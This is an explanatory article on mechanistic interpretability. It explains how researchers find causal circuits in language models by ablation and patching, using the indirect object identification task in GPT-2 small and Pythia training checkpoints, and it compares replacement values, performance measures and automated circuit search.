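# Finding causal circuits in language models by ablation, and what a final-checkpoint circuit can say about earlier training

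## Circuits, checkpoints and the example task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure by which a trained neural network's parameters produce its outputs. One of the main things they study is the circuit, the small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. They usually find a circuit by removing or replacing the output of one part of the network at a time and measuring how the behaviour changes.

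Nearly all of this work examines models after training has ended. Training changes a language model through many thousands of small adjustments, and a few groups have published copies of their models saved along the way. Researchers can run the same experiments on these partly trained copies as on the finished model.

### Inside the transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Circuit research is mostly done on decoder-only transformers, the design used in GPT models, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

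*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of this design in circuit research. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward block). Every head and MLP takes the current stream as input and adds its output back in. Because components can only add to the stream, a later component can erase an earlier one's output only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added, and an unembedding matrix converts it into logits.

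An MLP works on each position separately. Attention heads are what carry information from one position to another, and each head does this with four parameter matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The computation then runs as follows:

- The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the receiving position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position it could draw from.
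- It takes the dot product of the query with every key and applies softmax, which gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1.
- It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each source position and averages the values using those weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
- It multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

The formulas leave out a scaling constant and the way the model encodes word order. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head's work has two separable parts. The query and key parameters determine where the head attends, and the value and output parameters determine what it moves from there and in what form. An attention pattern alone therefore does not determine what a head writes. If two heads both put nearly all their attention on the name "Mary", one could raise the logit for "Mary" and the other could lower it.

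The plain sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer's components and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues set this aside for simplicity, but in a real model it makes the effect of one head's output on the logits depend partly on the size of everything else in the stream.

### Components and circuits

A *component* is one attention head or one MLP. The 160-million-parameter model in the Pythia series has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so it has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLPs). Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within that layer, so L8H9 is head 9 in layer 8. Both are counted from zero.

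Every component adds its output to a shared stream, where all the components in later layers can read it. A model is therefore a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another's input. The architecture determines which edges exist. In GPT-2, a layer's MLP reads the stream after that layer's heads have added to it, so there is an edge from each head to the MLP in the same layer. In the models from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so those edges don't exist.

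A *circuit* is a subgraph of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a stated task. This definition follows *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest subgraph that is faithful, meaning that the model keeps its behaviour when the experimenter corrupts everything outside the subgraph. The paper adds that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges.

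A circuit belongs to a task, which Tigges and colleagues define as a set of inputs, the expected outputs and a continuous measure of performance. Changing the prompts or the measure may change the circuit. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the model into nodes. Tigges and colleagues count both heads and MLPs as nodes. Wang and colleagues treated the same head at different token positions as separate nodes, and they left the MLPs out of their search. Because of choices like these, two published circuits for one task can differ even when the model is the same.

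### Indirect object identification

The task that Wang and colleagues chose has since become a standard test case. In indirect object identification, or IOI, the model receives an unfinished sentence that names two people, one of them twice. The usual example is:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The next word ought to be "Mary". The rule that solves the task is short: of the two names, give the one that occurs only once. Four labels mark the places in the prompt that matter:

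- **IO** is the indirect object, "Mary", which is the correct answer.
- **S1** is the first mention of the subject, the "John" in "Mary and John".
- **S2** is the second mention of the subject, the "John" who gives the drink.
- **END** is the last token, "to", where the model has to predict the next name.

S without a number stands for the repeated name itself. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They used only single-token names, so the model predicts the whole name in one step at END.

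In the example, the correct name comes first, so a model that always repeated the first name would appear to have solved the task. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of IOI during training, therefore includes both name orders for every template. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is still Mary, but her name comes second. On a balanced set of prompts, always repeating the first name gives the right answer exactly half the time.

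The usual measure of performance is the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one at END:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell(\mathrm{IO}) - \ell(\mathrm{S})$$

If "Mary" has a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 12, then LD is 2. Logits have no natural unit, but LD equals $\log p(\mathrm{IO}) - \log p(\mathrm{S})$, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio. With an LD of 2, "Mary" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "John". When researchers write that a model "prefers" a name, they mean only that this name has the higher logit.

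*Forced-choice accuracy* is the fraction of prompts on which LD is above zero. A model that picked between the two names at random would score 0.5. The reported mean logit difference averages LD over the same prompts, and the two numbers can point in opposite directions. Here are invented values for two checkpoints on five prompts:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
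| Prompt 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 4 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| Prompt 5 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Mean logit difference | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 80% | 40% |

Checkpoint A gets four prompts right by a small margin and one wrong by a large margin, so its mean LD is negative. Checkpoint B gets more prompts wrong than right but has a higher mean LD. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of LD, which matters when researchers remove components. If a removal cut LD from 4 to 1 on every prompt, accuracy would stay at 100%.

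Neither measure accounts for words other than the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's mean probability was only 49%, and most of the remaining probability must have gone to other words. The logit difference also rises by 1 whether the correct name's logit rises by 1 or the repeated name's falls by 1, and an explanation of how the model solves the task needs to distinguish these cases.

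### Checkpoints and the models that have them

Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, scores the model's predictions of each next token and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters after a particular step. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone with the file can give it prompts, read its logits and remove its components, just as they can with the finished model. The final checkpoint is the last one saved in the run under study, usually at the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

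Studies of circuits during training rely heavily on Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public collection of English text called the Pile, then trained all eight again on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion. Step 2,000 therefore comes after roughly 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training.

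Within each set, models of all sizes were also trained on the same data in the same order. If a 160-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model from the same set differ at step 2,000, the difference cannot come from their training text.

Researchers can't see a change that appears and disappears between two checkpoints, and after step 1,000, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Dahiya and Blondin judged this spacing too coarse for the early event they wanted to study, so they trained their own 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. They released the result as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). Many other public series are far sparser than Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding develops, did not use SmolLM3 because its checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart,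 which is about 94 billion tokens, or close to a third of an entire Pythia run.

Pythia's other weakness is that the original release has only one training run for each model size and dataset, so a pattern in that run might be a regular feature of training or an accident of its random starting point. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the original checkpoint schedule. Each run has a new random seed, which changes both the initial parameters and the contents of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. For the 160-million-parameter size, the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* also lists three runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the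 initial parameters, so researchers can separate the two effects. Cost limited the suite to small models, and nothing comparable exists for the larger Pythia models.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is mainly used to check whether a finding holds outside the Pythia family. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, along with hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, the training data and what is needed to reconstruct each batch. An OLMo step covers about 4 million tokens, twice as many as a Pythia step, so the two series have to be compared by tokens, not step numbers. The successor described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) goes up to 32 billion parameters and has thousands of checkpoints.

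The newest generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), goes through a further training stage after pretraining. This stage, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens from a different mixture of text. A circuit from the end of either stage could be called "final", so a study has to state which one it means.

Outsiders have almost none of this for the most capable commercial models. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies which give some internal access rarely include intermediate checkpoints. She said that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. The evidence on circuits during training therefore comes mostly from small open models and simple tasks like IOI.

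### The same head at different times

Training changes the numbers in a model's parameter matrices but not its architecture. Head L8H9 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model exists at step 0, when its matrices hold random numbers, and a researcher can measure it there, at step 143,000, or at any of the 152 checkpoints in between. A component's fixed position makes it easy to follow through training, but can also lead a researcher to assume that it had the same job throughout. At an earlier checkpoint, L8H9 might have done the same work more weakly, another head might have done it, or the model might have relied on a mechanism that it later lost.

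Tigges and colleagues observe that most circuit research on language models examines them at the end of pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the broader point that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. That is reasonable if one only wants to explain the finished model. But a claim about how the behaviour arose is a claim about earlier versions of the model, so it requires knowing when a circuit found at the last checkpoint also describes the model at an earlier one.

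## Removing a component and measuring the effect

To test a component at any checkpoint, researchers replace its output while the model runs and measure how much the score changes. The measured effect depends on what they replace the output with, which prompt they start from and how they score the result.

### The basic experiment

Take head L8H9 and the prompt about Mary and John. An ablation has four steps:

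1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit difference at END.
2. Run it again on the same prompt. When the computation reaches L8H9, discard the vector that the head was about to add to the residual stream and add a replacement value instead.
3. Let every later component compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the first.

The researcher repeats this over many prompts and averages. Write $o_c$ for the output of component $c$ and $r$ for the replacement value. The effect over $N$ prompts is

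$$E(c, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{LD}(x_n) - \mathrm{LD}(x_n \mid o_c \leftarrow r)\Big]$$

If removing the head lowers the mean logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0, the effect is 1.5. If removing it raises the mean to 4.0, the effect is −0.5, and the head's normal output was lowering the logit difference.

The formula measures the head's total effect. Part of this effect reaches the logits directly through the stream, and part passes through later components, whose input has changed. Some of those components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Path patching, a refinement used in circuit searches, confines the change to one chosen route. The researcher also has to decide whether to replace the head's output only at END or at every position.

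### What to put in its place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can lower the score. In *deletion*, the model loses information that the component supplied about the prompt. In *spoofing*, the replacement adds false information. This information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict information from other components and put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want to measure deletion, but every replacement value also causes some spoofing.

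Setting a component's output to **zero** is the simplest choice, and it shows how the model performs when the component adds nothing. But zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing in training makes it neutral. Suppose a head's output in some direction lies between 4.5 and 5.5 on every prompt. The later layers have only received values near 5. Zeroing the head removes the whole value, although only the variation of up to 0.5 around 5 depends on the prompt.

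The choice between replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with their means matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment done both ways. The resulting drops in performance had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Average activations can also change during training, so zeroing the same head at two checkpoints may remove a different amount of constant output each time.

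**A mean over a dataset** keeps the 5 and removes the variation, so the experiment measures how much the score depends on what the component outputs for this particular prompt. The choice of dataset matters because the mean retains whatever its prompts have in common. Every IOI prompt is completed by a name, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would look unimportant under a mean taken over IOI prompts. The mean may also be a vector that the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest has a mean of 0.

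**A position-wise mean** is a separate average of the component's output for each token position. It preserves whatever the component outputs because of position alone. This works only if a given position plays the same role in every prompt. With IOI templates of different lengths, for example, the tenth token might be S2 in one prompt and "the" in another, and their average would represent neither. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) therefore averages over a large, separate set of arithmetic problems, aligned so that comparable positions are averaged together.

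Replacing a component's activation with **an activation from a matched prompt** tests for a narrower effect, and is what "activation patching" usually means. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Replacing one of them with the corresponding activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark. Using an Italian version of the prompt instead would locate components that respond to the language. Both activations come from ordinary text, so the patched model is less likely to end up in a state that never arose in training.

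Patching can't detect anything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss components that only signal that the answer is a country. They still recommend patching over ablation in most situations. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, circuits scored well more easily under patching but were unsatisfying on inspection, while mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. The paper also lists objections to mean ablation, including that it can push a model out of distribution and remove variation the model needs. Most of the weights in the paper's models are zero, so the comparison may not apply to ordinary transformers.

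Even on one task, the choice of matched prompt affects which components patching detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the three main name mover heads of GPT-2 small, which attend from END to the correct name and copy it. When the matched prompt differed only at S2, patching with the logit difference as the measure detected one of the three heads. When the matched prompt had different names at S1 and IO, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

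A matched prompt can also introduce its own answer. If the source prompt contains "Alice", a head that copies names will write "Alice" into the run about Mary and John. Dahiya and Blondin point out that an apparent improvement could then come from the competing name rather than from the loss of the original output. For this reason, they used an average over many prompts when they tested heads that copy names.

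**Norm-matched noise** replaces an activation with a random vector rescaled to the same length, so it doesn't introduce another name. This tests whether the score depends on the original content at all. Dahiya and Blondin used noise to check a patching result at the final checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where they replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5. An activation from a matched prompt lowered the mean logit difference by 4.123, and noise lowered it by 4.126. The drop therefore came from losing the original state at S2 rather than from the name the matched prompt supplied.

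But a random vector of the right length is still unlike anything the model produces. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that a related method, which adds strong noise to the token embeddings at the start of the run, disrupts the model's normal behavior. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise at S2, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to S1. When a real name was swapped in instead, the attention pattern stayed the same except that the two names traded places. Noise also made L0H10 appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

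**A learned constant** is Li and Janson's proposal for reducing spoofing. They choose the one fixed vector that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid o_c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction is from it. No formula gives the answer, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps and stops early when the loss on separate data no longer improves.

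The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, and neither do a zero, a mean or an activation from a randomly chosen prompt. Li and Janson prove that none of these can do less damage than the best constant: a random replacement does the average damage of the values it might take, and an average can't be below the minimum. They attribute any excess over the minimum to spoofing. Their measurements on IOI in GPT-2 small suggest that the excess is large:

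| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched-prompt effects | Learned constant's effect as a share of this effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Learned constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing the output with a learned constant avoided about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing, even though the constant carries no information about the prompt. The method is biased, however, because the optimiser picks the value that makes the component look as dispensable as possible. If most prompts in the dataset had the same answer, the constant could supply that answer. Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might convey some information to the later layers.

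Some findings hold across different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. Removing the heads by substituting zeros, means or activations matched to each problem always cut accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%.

Smaller effects depend more on what replaces the removed activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacements were activations from other prompts, but in none when they were position-wise means. With zeros, the advantage disappeared, and in two Pythia models it reversed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablations to identify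 backup heads, which take over when others fail. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

Patching between two prompts uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Researchers can insert one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or insert one from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, although neither requires random noise. Zero and mean ablation are forms of noising, since they damage a clean run.

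*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the restoring version. One pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, a second runs "The Colosseum is in", and a third repeats the second with one saved activation in place. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. In research, the experimenter repeats the third pass across layers, positions and prompt pairs. Zhang and Nanda express the result as the share of the lost score that comes back:

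$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the share is 3/6, or one half.

Corrupting and restoring can find different components, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain using two logic gates. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Both feed into C, and the score is 4 if C outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while if it is an OR gate, one is enough.

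| Experiment | Inputs to C (A, B) | Score with AND | Score with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean run, B corrupted | 1, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 1, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted run, B restored | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 |

Corrupting either input of the AND gate, A or B, lowers the score by 4 points, so corruption reveals both. Restoring only one input has no effect because the other is still corrupted. With the OR gate, corrupting either input alone changes nothing, and restoring either one recovers the full score. Corrupting and restoring both reveal C with either gate. A researcher who only corrupts one component at a time would conclude that A and B play no part in the OR gate, even though corrupting both drops the score to 0.

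In real transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head's output forms something like an AND gate with it, and a head with a backup forms something like an OR gate with that backup. Removing the head and its backup together is one way to expose the backup.

Restoring one component can also recover the answer when the circuit includes others. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer because its saved activation came from a run in which the head worked normally. Corrupting the head would show that it is also part of the circuit.

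Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring activations in a corrupted run, so their advice on prompts and measures is less certain for ablation, which starts from an intact run.

### The choice of measure

Both papers by these researchers favour the logit difference. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is therefore about the same whatever the other components add. A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no direct effect on the difference.

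Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Whether researchers measure probability or logit difference can change where a computation appears to take place. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

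Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that hurt performance. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, that lower the correct name's logit. On Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, so L11H10, which lowered the probability by 0.022, went undetected. When they replaced all three name mentions with unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Both heads were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

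*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores a connection by how much zeroing it lowers the correct answer's log probability. Log probability reflects changes in small probabilities better than raw probability does, but it levels off once the model is nearly certain, and it doesn't show whether a component favours "Mary" or names in general.

Accuracy can fail to show a component's effect, because it changes only when removing the component changes which name the model scores higher. It is more useful for checking whether the model still answers correctly with a whole circuit.

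KL divergence compares the full output distributions before and after the change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the clean run, and $Q(t)$ is its probability in the altered run. The measure includes changes in the probabilities of tokens that the researcher didn't think to compare. But it is never negative, so it shows that the output changed but not whether the task score went up or down.

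The logit difference can also be misleading. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong name, and a patch that merely damages the model will then lower that name's logit and raise the score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Dahiya and Blondin add a third name, ALT, that is absent from the prompt, and measure $\ell(\mathrm{IO}) - \max\{\ell(\mathrm{S}), \ell(\mathrm{ALT})\}$. This score rises only if the correct name's logit increases relative to the larger of the other two.

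Whatever measure they use, researchers need to include the components that lower the score. Otherwise, a circuit with only half of the helpful components may appear to recover the model's full performance. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. A circuit can even outscore the full model, which makes it a poor description of what the whole model does. Yao and colleagues found circuits that did this. On questions about which country a landmark is in, GPT-2 medium ranked the right answer in its top ten 16% of the time, and the circuit alone did so 36% of the time. They suggest that noise from the other components had been hindering the model.

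The sign of an effect can change during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports an example from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a bracket-matching task. Zeroing head L7H4 lowered the score by 0.280 at step 1,000 but raised it by 0.242 at step 32,000. If only the size of the effect were recorded, the head would seem about equally important at both steps.

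### Zeros and means in Pythia-1B

In the bracket task, the next closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After "( [ ]", for example, it must be ")". Ji and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of one randomly chosen wrong one. They used both synthetic strings made only of brackets and brackets in natural contexts.

The model has eight heads in its first layer. Ji and colleagues removed all eight together at the final checkpoint, once with zeros and once with position-wise means:

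| | Synthetic strings | Natural contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the intact model | 3.56 | 13.16 |
| Drop with zeros | 1.78 (50%) | 2.28 (17%) |
| Drop with position-wise means | 0.14 (4%) | 1.69 (13%) |

On synthetic strings, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros halves the score, while replacing them with their means barely affects it. The means keep the average output at each position and discard what is specific to the string. The heads' contribution to the score on these strings therefore comes mostly from output that doesn't depend on the particular brackets. Later layers evidently rely on that output, but the result gives little reason to think that the heads supply much information about which bracket is open.

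On natural contexts, replacing the heads' outputs with their means does about three-quarters as much damage as replacing them with zeros. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends more on the heads' input-specific output there. This is the most likely explanation, but the natural sample has only 187 scored positions, compared with 11,882 in the synthetic sample. The text at the same position in two natural contexts may also be unrelated, so substituting the average could itself cause some of the damage.

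Comparing the raw drops is also misleading. Zero ablation lowers the score by more points on natural contexts (2.28 versus 1.78), but the intact model scores nearly four times as high there, so the proportional loss is much smaller.

If a researcher tracked these heads through training by replacing their outputs only with zeros, a growing effect could mean that the heads had begun supplying more information about the brackets, or equally that later layers had come to depend on a fixed output. Running both replacements at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

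## Searching for the circuit

Ablating components one at a time gives a list of heads and MLPs that affect the score, but it doesn't show how they connect. To assemble a circuit, researchers also have to measure how one component affects another.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* for this purpose. It needs a sender (one head), a receiver (the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream) and two prompts. Their original prompt was an ordinary IOI sentence. The altered prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so it had no single correct answer. One measurement takes four forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on a prompt:

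1. Run the altered prompt and record the sender's output.
2. Run the original prompt and record every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from pass 1 and hold every other head at its output from pass 2. Let the MLPs compute as usual, and record the input that would reach the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the value from pass 3. Let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

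Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 blocks every route through a third head, leaving only the direct connection and the routes through MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the technique to any number of paths.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

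Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. At each stage they used path patching to find heads that fed into the ones they had already found, then studied where the new heads attended and what those heads wrote to the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues began with the direct route from each head to the logits at END. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These three heads are the *name mover heads*, which copy the correct name. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the correct name's logit and are called *negative name mover heads*. The researchers speculate that these two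 heads limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the model has seen the repeated name, so the key there probably carries little information about the task. They therefore traced the queries at END and found that four heads feed them, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. These *S-inhibition heads* attend from END to S2, the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John".

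The S-inhibition heads' output signals which name is repeated and where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from prompts that kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names lowered it to −0.99, so position matters more than the name.

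The S-inhibition heads read this information at S2, and path patching through their values identified two kinds of head that write it there. *Duplicate-token heads* attend from S2 back to S1, and *induction heads* attend from S2 to the word after S1, which is "went" in the example. Induction heads normally continue a repeated pattern by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". They depend on *previous-token heads*, which record at each position which token came just before it. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output points to the first "John" and signals that the name is a duplicate. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys added one duplicate-token head and two induction heads with blurrier attention patterns.

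Finally, the researchers ablated all three name movers together to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers selected eight of these as *backup name mover heads*. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers when nothing is ablated. Of the remaining four, two copy both names equally and two attend mainly to a mention of "John".

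| Class | Number | Heads | Main attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | END to IO |
| Negative name mover | 2 | L10H7, L11H10 | END to IO |
| S-inhibition | 4 | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | END to S2 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | S2 to S1 |
| Induction | 4 | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | S2 to the token after S1 |
| Previous-token | 2 | L2H2, L4H11 | Token after S1 to S1 |
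| Backup name mover | 8 | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | END to various names |

The 26 heads account for most of the behaviour, but GPT-2 small also needs computation in its MLPs that the circuit doesn't describe. Removing any single MLP after the first layer left the model able to do the task, but removing all of them together made it fail.

Even so, this is the historical reference case for circuits in language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) calls it a landmark. The paper also notes that programs increasingly find a circuit's components, but explaining what those components do still largely takes human analysis.

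### Testing edges one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies task prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm starts with the model's whole graph $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$ and works from the output back to the input:

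1. Take the next component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Remove that edge temporarily by giving it the activation from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. Compare the candidate's predictions with the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. Delete the edge permanently if the divergence rises by less than the threshold, and otherwise restore it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

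5. Repeat for every edge into that component, then move to the next component.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC deletes edges as it goes, so the order in which it tests them can change the circuit it finds. If two heads form an OR gate, ACDC deletes the edge it tests first and keeps the second, which is now essential. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

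The choice of measure also matters, and the logit difference did worse here than it does for single patches. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC recovered the edges of the manual IOI circuit, where 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. It never recovered the negative name movers with the logit difference, because removing a harmful head raises the score. It recovered them with KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds.

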